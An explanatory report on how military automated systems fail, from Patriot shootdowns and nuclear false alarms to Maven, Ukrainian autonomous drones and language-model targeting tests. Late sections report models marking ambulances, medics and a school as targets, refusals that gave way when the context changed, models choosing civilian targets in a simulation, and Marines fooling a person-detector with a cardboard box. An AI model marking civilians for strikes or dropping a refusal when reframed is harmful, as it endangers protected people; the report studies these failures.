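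At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew below were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

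FlightGlobal, which quotes a separate US Central Command report, adds that the crew had up to 50 tracks to monitor and fired from a range of 25 kilometres. The same battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

Several safeguards should have prevented the launch, and the British inquiry explains why each one failed.

| Safeguard | Why it did not prevent the shot |
|---|---|
| Rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles | They covered many types from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat, and the descending Tornado fitted them |
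| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning |
| Unencrypted IFF, which all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| The wider air picture from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbour |
| Air routes | The route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were or where they could fire |
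| The crew | Their training stressed quick reactions and trust in the system, and neglected false alarms |

A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

The people responsible for Patriot already knew about several of these weaknesses. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to Ding, but operators did not learn about this in training, so the crew did not anticipate it.

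Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. On 2 April, the system falsely showed an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley says investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. Ding says, more specifically, that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered the launchers brought to ready. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

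The missile flew towards a target that was not there. As it got close, it turned on its own seeker, which detected a US Navy F/A-18C. The missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

This is Hawley's account. The Defense Science Board's summary instead says that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's account is more detailed and fits the evidence of ghost tracks, but the Board's full report is secret. Scharre wrote in 2016 that Army investigators still did not know why the missile had hit the jet. Hawley doesn't say how long the crew had to decide. By his account, the standby rule that commanders had introduced for safety meant that an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

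An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles in that war. The Army has since added oversight and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

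### False alarms at Thule and in the Soviet Union

Nuclear warning systems face an even more lopsided problem than Patriot did, because the attack they are built to detect has never happened. On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the moon rising over Norway and reported what looked like a large Soviet missile attack.

The usual explanation is that the system mistimed the moon's echo. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away takes about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, by which time the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the computer matches the moon's echo to one of the later pulses, the moon seems to be only a few thousand kilometres away. The designers obviously knew about the moon, but apparently did not expect the radar to detect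 it.

Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Colorado reportedly asked where Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was. He was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States seem very unlikely. The radar was also too new to be trusted much. The story has been retold many times, and the accounts of what people said are less reliable than the general course of events.

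The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came at a much tenser time. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down an airliner on its way to Seoul and killed 269 people. Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, says the Soviet Union was on alert because it feared retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, its satellite warning system, Oko, reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

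Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead. According to Scharre, Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he suspected the new computer system. If the missiles had been real, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. Scharre points out that the hotline to Washington would have been little help, because the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not it was real.

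In both false alarms, people doubted the machine because of something they knew from other sources. During the radar alarm, they knew that Khrushchev was in New York, and during the satellite alarm, they knew what a sensible American first strike would look like. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had much less outside information with which to question the machine. An anti-radiation missile was a plausible threat in a war, and the battery had only a poor link to the people who might have known that a Tornado was returning.

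This sort of doubt is an unreliable safeguard, though. Petrov reasoned from the assumption that a real attack would be massive. If the United States had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a true warning. It's also unclear how much his decision changed. Scharre, who calls this perhaps the most frightening near-accident of all time, accepts that nobody can know what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack.

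### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, which means, in a definition that UNIDIR quotes, that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". A fault in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

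Perrow's main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and the light that should have warned the operators also failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

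None of these faults would have been very serious alone, and engineers could have prevented any one of them, but Perrow argues that they cannot foresee all the combinations. More safety equipment doesn't necessarily solve this, because every new valve and warning light can also fail or mislead. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

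Perrow also thought that a system with both properties needs two opposite kinds of management, which an organisation can't fully combine. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone acts fast and in step, while complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can tell what is going wrong.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations do run dangerous technology with few accidents. Their standard examples are aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control. These organisations defer to the most expert person on the spot, whatever that person's rank, study small failures closely, and move authority up or down as the situation demands. In Sagan's comparison of the two theories, this one is more optimistic than Perrow's.

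Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but he also says that Patriot units lacked the habits of a high-reliability organisation and still lacked them in 2017. The Army trained its operators with rote drills and moved them to other jobs before they became really proficient. He thinks it would be hard for Patriot units to become more like submarine crews, partly because several of the most reliable military units have had to build subcultures that put them at odds with the rest of their service.

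The optimistic theory applies less well to war. Ding notes that many of the military operations its researchers studied, such as carrier flights outside combat, protected safety from competing goals. A Patriot crew, by contrast, has to weigh the risk of killing a friendly pilot against the risk of letting a missile through.

Letting experienced people depart from normal procedure does not always help either. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's captain had got used to running its navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards.

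Ding thinks both theories start too late, after a system has reached its users. He instead points to how the US military buys software, in a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing, so that operators first try a system when it is too late to change much. This fits the Tornado case better than Perrow's theory of surprising combinations does, because the broad missile rules and unreliable IFF were known problems, even though it took a combination of them to kill the crew. The ghost track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 is closer to what Perrow described.

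Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software that it had developed in short cycles with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. Ding admits that this was one mission and that the consequences of a mistake were smaller than with a weapon. The case does show that an organisation with 12 hours to respond, rather than one minute, can deal with a circumstance it had not planned for.

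### When identical weapons repeat one error

Scharre's 2016 report applies Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He accepts that better design, testing and training reduce the number of failures, but he doesn't think care alone is enough. He points out that the organisations behind the major nuclear and space accidents were neither sloppy nor lazy. Since some failures will happen anyway, he wants armed forces to consider how much damage a weapon could do after it starts to fail and before a person stops it.

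He compares weapons that attack radars, supposing that all of them have the same flaw and mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has picked, so it has little chance to find the wrong one. If it does, the operator can stop launching more. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for two and a half hours, so it has more opportunity to make the mistake but can make it only once. A reusable drone that fired without human approval could keep attacking the wrong things until it ran out of missiles.

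The damage grows if an air force owns many of these drones. Fifty of them with four missiles each could carry out 200 mistaken attacks before anyone understood the problem. Like IDA, Scharre expects identical machines to repeat one another's errors, and he thinks thousands of people would be extremely unlikely to do so. He adds that without a person approving each attack, the errors may continue after the first one.

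His best evidence that identical machines can fail together comes from the F-22, an American fighter without autonomous weapons. When eight F-22s crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed that crossing it would cause the failure.

The Patriot record supports Scharre only in part. The batteries presumably ran much the same software, yet their errors did not spread across the force. The Tornado shootdown required both a broken IFF on the aircraft and a descent towards a battery that had not loaded the other codes. Identical weapons fail together when they all meet the same trigger, as the F-22s did at the date line, but they may fail one at a time if the trigger is an unlucky combination of local conditions.

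People are also less independent than Scharre suggests. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the same system, and in Hawley's view rote training had made the operators as brittle as the software. A person approved the first mistaken shot, at the Tornado. Human approval did let commanders change the procedure afterward, but the change did not prevent a second shootdown ten days later. The Air Force stopped the launches altogether only after that second shootdown.

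### The limits of the evidence

People remember these few cases because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they are good evidence of how such failures can happen but not of how often they do.

Even for Patriot, which has the best data, the failure rate depends on the denominator. Scharre counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Ding gets 25 percent by adding the F-16 incident, in which Patriot never fired. Two losses in all 41,000 coalition flights is about one in 20,000. The 18 percent figure shows how far to trust a decision to fire, while one in 20,000 is closer to the risk a pilot faced on each flight. The Defense Science Board adds that some 60 batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error could produce a few deaths.

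The records also have gaps. The Board says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents. According to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*, the British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because investigators struggled to get American technical data in a format they could use. Accounts differ on the date of the shootdown, which Scharre gives as 24 March.

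These accounts of nuclear false alarms can't be used to calculate a meaningful failure rate, because none of them records how many false alarms duty officers quietly dismissed or how many nights the systems worked without trouble. The fact that every known false alarm ended peacefully shouldn't be reassuring either, because if one had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

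Perrow's theory and its rival are both hard to test. Perrow says only that an accident will come eventually, so a long period without one does not refute him, and the high-reliability researchers can explain any accident by saying that the organisation was not reliable enough. Hawley makes a more modest claim, which the Patriot record supports. He says human factors specialists can predict quite well what kinds of error an automated system will produce, but are very weak at predicting when the errors will come or how many there will be.

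## How do military image recognition and autonomous vehicles perform in the field?

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images with software. The results now go into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines them with radar and signals data and recommends targets and weapons. The published accuracy figures cover only object recognition, not the platform's recommendations.

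Maven's first field trial took place in the Middle East that December, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The software labelled objects in video from a ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. UAS Vision reports that the software improved markedly in just over a week, after a few updates.

Military Times reports a later comparison with human analysts, based on Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the analysts were working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Figures for Afghanistan and the Philippines come from a 2026 book on Maven by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, which *Point, click, destroy* reviews.

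| Date | Conditions | Objects correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Drone video in the Middle East | About 60% after a few days, about 80% after just over a week |
| Published in 2024 | Tests alongside human analysts | About 60% for Maven, 84% for the analysts |
| Published in 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% for Maven |
| Published in 2026 | Models that had worked in Afghanistan, then in the Philippines | 70%, then 30% |

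In the comparison with analysts, Maven made two and a half times as many mistakes as people did. There is no human score for bad weather. Analysts also see less through cloud, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much of Maven's drop in accuracy is specific to the machine. Maven may have improved between 2017 and 2024 despite scoring 60 percent in both tests, since the tests were different and may have used different objects and cameras.

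None of the percentages separates missed objects from false alarms. A model that misses four trucks in ten could score about the same as one that reports trucks where there are none, but the two kinds of error would cause very different problems.

The drop in the Philippines looks like distribution shift, since people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. According to the review, the algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The tanks are a harder problem than the snow, because a tank without a turret is usually a wreck, and a model that confidently labelled it "tank" might lead someone to attack it again. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, so fixing each gap is slow unless the pictures already exist.

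These numbers are old. American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so the 70 percent probably dates from before then, and the comparison with analysts is at least two years old. The models have very likely changed since then, but Military Times still used the comparison in March 2026 to describe what Maven can do. No newer figure seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number.

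Meanwhile, the military has come to use Maven much more. Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. That figure measures speed, and there is no public count of how many of those targets the software had identified correctly. The war's best-known wrong target, a school in the Iranian town of Minab, seems to have come from out-of-date records rather than image recognition.

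### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Weather and scenery caused Maven's known drops in accuracy, but in a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, people caused the errors on purpose. Scharre describes the trial in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Hauptman (2023) retells the story in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*. DARPA's Squad X programme aimed to give a small infantry unit a better picture of its surroundings, partly with a system that detects people.

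A DARPA team worked with a group of Marines for six days to improve the system. According to Business Insider, the Marines then devised a game to test it. Eight of them put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

The system probably failed because it had been trained mostly on people on foot, and a somersaulting Marine looks quite different. Nothing suggests that a camera or radio link had failed, so this is unusually clear evidence about recognition itself. The cardboard box is a slightly different case, because a detector that finds no person in a picture of a box has, in a sense, read the picture correctly. A human sentry would still go and look, because boxes don't normally move across roads. The failure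 was partly an error of specification, since the developers had asked for a detector of people when a guard post needs a detector of anything unusual.

The trial falls somewhere between a safety failure and an attack. The Marines had six days' knowledge of the system they were trying to defeat, but fir branches are ordinary camouflage. With some imagination, an opponent may be able to defeat such a system in a day without technical skill.

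The game is weak evidence because eight people played it once, with no human sentries for comparison. A current model's training data, with hundreds of millions of pictures, probably includes many gymnasts, so the model might handle the somersaults better than the box.

### Stalled boats and overheated drones

When a vehicle stops, it is harder to tell whether AI was at fault, because the cause could also be its motors, batteries, radios or operators. In May 2025 more than a dozen US Navy drone boats failed during an exercise off California, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, according to Nana Bianca's *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story about the arms maker Anduril. So many failures in one exercise suggest a shared cause, such as software or a communications link, more than separate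 breakdowns. But shared software can fail without any model misjudging its surroundings, since a control program that rejects a command would also stop the boats.

Separate Navy tests that summer also went wrong. In one in July 2025, videos of which Reuters obtained, a drone boat stalled and officials scrambled to fix a software glitch. Another drone boat then hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The glitch may explain the stall, but not why the second boat failed to avoid the first. A stationary boat is a common obstacle, so if the second boat was steering itself, hitting one would be a worse failure than the stall.

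Drone boats have also done well. In June 2025 Navy engineers launched the Lightfish, an uncrewed boat, from South Carolina to cross the Atlantic. The Department of Defense says the aim was to show that people could command such a boat across an ocean, so the voyage tested endurance and communications more than autonomous decision-making. A Saronic boat helped rescue a stranded helicopter crew in the Iran war, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*.

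The same article summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on a much larger test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, which the US Army held in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. About 9,700 soldiers fought a simulated war for ten days against an American unit that played the Chinese army. Temperatures reached about 43°C. A reporter who spent four days there gives the fullest account in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), and most of the failures turn out to have little to do with AI:

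- **Heat and batteries.** Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated if it stayed in the air too long, and soldiers laid T-shirts dipped in ice over hot equipment. The crew of another company's drone had to wait for its battery to charge, then needed ten more minutes to get it flying.
- **Links.** Drones lost contact behind ridges, and jamming by the simulated enemy disturbed their video until the operators flew higher.
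- **Integration.** Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to the Army's new command network. None of the soldiers whom DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were on it.
- **Operators.** A spokesman for Teledyne, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, said his company had very little time to train the soldiers. The Army also kept company staff out of the training area, so the makers could not easily tell an operator's mistake from a malfunction.

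The soldiers made little use of AI in their drones. Some drones could follow a target automatically or fly home after losing their link, but the soldiers identified targets themselves from the video. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, another summary of the Journal's report, says that American AI systems proved unable to fight. This claim is odd, because the article's evidence is hot servers, flat batteries and lost connections, and it also says that AI was not helping the drone operators.

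The drones that lost their links behind the ridges ran into trouble because they had too little autonomy. A drone that could navigate and find its target on its own would not need a link, which is a large part of why armies want more autonomy.

The Army also had reason to expect the heat. At an earlier Project Convergence, in Arizona in 2020, it was so hot that aircraft tyres burst on the runway, according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). Somebody in the Army therefore knew that desert heat could damage equipment, and either the designers never learned this or they accepted the risk.

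Other things in the Mojave went well. One platoon, down to a single armoured vehicle and a few soldiers on foot, used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles while staying hidden. A water-cooled drone, the Perimeter 8, worked day and night. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters that what really worked was the shared picture of where everyone was on the battlefield, as quoted in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). Military officials also said that sharing data had cut the time for planning missions and briefing units by two-thirds. These are real gains, but they were reported by the people running the programme, and faster planning does not necessarily produce better plans.

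### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ukraine is a harder test than the Mojave because the enemy adapts every week and both sides already use AI in large numbers of drones. In most of these drones, a pilot chooses the target and the AI only keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch, when jamming is likely to cut the pilot's link.

The software works less well when it has to find targets itself. Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works in large offensives, where vehicles are out in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times.

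Matviyuk gave a rough estimate in an interview, not a test result, but he had no obvious reason to make his own products look worse than they are. Maven's scores, which Military Times treats as confirmation, are weak support at best because Maven's worst published figure concerns weather and visibility, not nets and paint. His account adds that hidden vehicles are the normal case on that front, so a model that does well only on exposed ones is usually outside its operating conditions.

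### The ten-drone claim

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that drones had already killed without human control. By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten drones towards the front near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying that the operators could see no video and that the drones would kill everything they saw. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

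The claim comes from one man in the drone business, Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports Ukraine's official position that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. His statement makes Kokhanovskyy's claim more believable, although it describes testing rather than fielding.

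Even if it is true, it is almost no evidence of how well the drones performed. Nobody has published how many of the ten hit anything, how many crashed, or what they flew past. If everything in view was a target, the software's task was easier than that of most military recognition systems, because it never had to distinguish friend from enemy or soldier from civilian. The people who chose the area had presumably already made those distinctions. Because the drones sent back no video, there may be no record to settle these points.

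### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once nearby, the drone was to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

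No Russian source has confirmed this, so the evidence comes from wreckage. The drones had no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them by radio, but a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no radio either. A camera and pictures of the terrain in the drone's memory suggest that it navigated by landmarks. Only the program code bears directly on how the final target was chosen. Ukrainian officials say the code was unencrypted and showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

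Outsiders have checked only part of this. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones that had come down without exploding, and the chip company Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed one of its cheap commercial modules. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet, points out that the remains of the drone that killed the three people do not appear in the article. An autonomous final attack is the best explanation, but it is still an inference, and one of the warring parties supplied the most important evidence.

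If the inference is right, the drone seems to have made an error of navigation or control rather than mistaken a student for a propane tank. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded. The cause could be anything from the software to a gust of wind. A Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality, where walls and weather may differ from those in Zaporizhzhia, but nobody has shown that this contributed to the failure.

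The crash may count as a safety failure because it was unintended, but the attack itself was deliberate. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, and a drone that worked perfectly might well have killed as many people.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Yet CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that Russia has kept using another drone, the V2U, despite civilian casualties, and has probably used it as a fully autonomous weapon. As in the Zaporizhzhia case, the report infers autonomy from missing communication parts, but it also considers how the drones behaved in flight. Whether Zaporizhzhia was the first case depends on the standard of documentation required.

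### Who publishes the results

The Army and its suppliers usually respond to reports of failed trials by saying that tests exist to find faults. In 2020 Army leaders said they hoped Project Convergence would show they were willing to fail in public, and a general told Defense News that one of his new shells "didn't go off every time". After the Mojave exercise, Alex Miller, a senior Army technology official, said the exercise had let the Army check companies' claims about their products. Anduril acknowledged that the Bolt-M had overheated and said it was speeding up changes to the drone's procedures, software and cooling.

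A test in the California desert is the right place to discover that a drone overheats. But finding a fault helps only if someone fixes it and tests the system again before soldiers depend on it, and outsiders mostly can't see whether that happens. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that the Army will give parts of its new command network to more units, though some parts may go no further. Army leaders called the exercise a success on the day it ended, but less than two weeks later the command that evaluates the network was still working on its results and had nothing to share.

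The public learns about successes mainly from the people who build or buy these systems, and about failures mainly from journalists. These sources are biased in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think the biases cancel out. Journalists also see some failures much more easily than others. A visitor to the Mojave can watch a drone land early or a soldier wrap a T-shirt around an antenna. To notice that a model has labelled a lorry as a launcher, someone has to compare the label with what was there, and usually only the military has the data to do that, which it rarely publishes. In an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman complained that the US government will not even say whether its main AI systems work. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of failures caused by heat, batteries and radios, and understates the share caused by recognition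 errors.

Weak claims can also seem stronger as people repeat them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that uses software to summarize news reports. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls Kokhanovskyy's story the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* describes the July strike as one of the first confirmed cases and says the drone itself selected and struck the petrol station. According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall. Anyone using this monitor to count autonomous attacks would record two confirmed cases, but the underlying reports provide only one man's claim and a fairly strong inference.

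## What do language models and AI agents do outside the situations they were prepared for?

Maven's recognition software looks for a set list of objects in pictures from known kinds of camera, so when American forces took it from Afghanistan to the Philippines, they could at least tell that its surroundings had changed. Developers of general-purpose language models, by contrast, train them on text and pictures about almost everything and test them on a selection of tasks, and customers then decide what to use them for. So nobody can describe the models' operating conditions precisely enough to say whether a particular military job falls inside them.

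Broad training should make such a model less likely to fail in snow or jungle. But developers mostly test for the uses they expect and allow, and several forbid the public to use their models for weapons, so almost any military task may fall outside their tests. Armed forces are using the models anyway. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that American forces used language models in Iran to identify and rank targets, and that adoption has far outpaced anyone's ability to test the models for real use.

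Language models and AI agents also fail differently from image classifiers, which return a wrong label when they fail. A language model can give a wrong answer with a fluent explanation that reads much like its explanation for a right one. An AI agent can take an action that nobody authorised, and that action has effects even if nobody relies on the agent's output.

### Civilians, ambulances and a school

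In November 2026 Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, published a study of how 14 current models mark targets in pictures. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and several Chinese models. Bloomberg's account of the study, carried by NDTV as *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, describes three tests.

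In nearly 400 drone simulations, Vals asked models to find military targets in images that resembled the war in Ukraine and contained civilians and civilian infrastructure. Some models repeatedly marked ambulances and medics caring for the wounded as targets, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. These models also failed to treat journalists in press vests and soldiers with their hands up as protected.

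Albeu reports that the share of trials in which a model marked at least one target was 79 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 78 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 71 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 17 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These shares are not error rates, because when a picture also contains an armoured vehicle, marking only the vehicle is right and returning nothing is wrong. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned an empty list, so their low scores may reflect a tendency not to mark targets as much as good recognition. A model that refused a request in one context often complied when the context changed.

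In another test, Vals showed models a synthetic picture and asked whether people were visible. If a model said yes, Vals showed it the same place after an air strike. Most models kept answering even after seeing the dead. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after several rounds. In one run, Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children before it wrote that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people".

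Those answers could all have been correct, because there were people in the pictures, and the model would have scored full marks on an accuracy test. The problem was how the answers were used, which the model could only infer from the pictures that followed. Vals and the companies call this misuse because it breaks the companies' rules for the public. A military customer might have permission to make the same request, and answering it would then be the intended behavior, but the model's inability to tell a medic from a fighter would still be a failure.

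The best-known result concerns the primary school in Minab that an American strike hit on 28 February 2026. Vals asked each model 32 times to mark military objectives on real satellite images of the area. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of its 32 trials, more than any other model, and OpenAI's models marked it in none of theirs.

The pictures contained enough information to avoid the mistake. They dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the military compound next door, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Albeu adds that one of them showed a playground with children. But Vals counted a mark if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline, so a careless box around the whole compound might count as a mark on the school. A school next to a military compound is also hard for anyone to identify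 from above, and the press accounts don't include a score for human analysts with the same pictures. All 32 trials concern one place, so they show that Opus 5.5 makes this mistake consistently there, but not how often it would mark a school somewhere else.

The study is also limited because Vals tested public models, not weapons or the versions that companies adapt for governments, and left out military doctrine, legal checks and human oversight. Vals did not ask the models to decide on strikes, because they usually refused such requests. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the models are also slow for real-time targeting and that drones carry little computing power. Vals thinks a more immediate risk is that someone will use the models to label large amounts of combat video as training data for autonomous weapons. A mislabelled ambulance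 would then teach a smaller, faster model that ambulances are targets.

Vals also found that Anthropic's models have become more likely to mark targets. CNews reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked them in 6 percent of cases and Opus 5.5 in 92 percent. These figures presumably come from a different set of trials than Albeu's 71 percent. Vals links the rise to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of its "constitution", the document that sets out how its models should behave, which made it more supportive of national-security uses. The timing fits, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain the rise. For example, a model that recognises more objects in a picture will tend to mark more of them.

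Anthropic's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the study measured image recognition, not competence in a real military operation, and that today's best models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has argued that this admission of unreliability should rule out decision-support systems as well. Decision-support systems often differ from autonomous weapons in having a person check the output, but automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, is likely to affect that person. Her argument is strong where the check is hurried or routine, but it rules out too much if reviewers catch a good share of the errors.

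### Target choices in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models choose targets in a written simulation. Unlike the Vals models, they did not have to interpret pictures, so a strike on a civilian object could not result from misreading one. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for nations in a crisis that developed over several turns. Across 90 simulations set in three regions of the world, Drinkall recorded how often each model chose civilian targets. Drinkall also gave each model's strikes a simulated casualty value, a measure of how much civilian harm a commander will tolerate, adapted from military doctrine.

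All three models broke the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that forbids attacks on civilian objects. Drinkall reports breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with an average casualty value of 28.4. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes, with an average casualty value of 17.6. Across the models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

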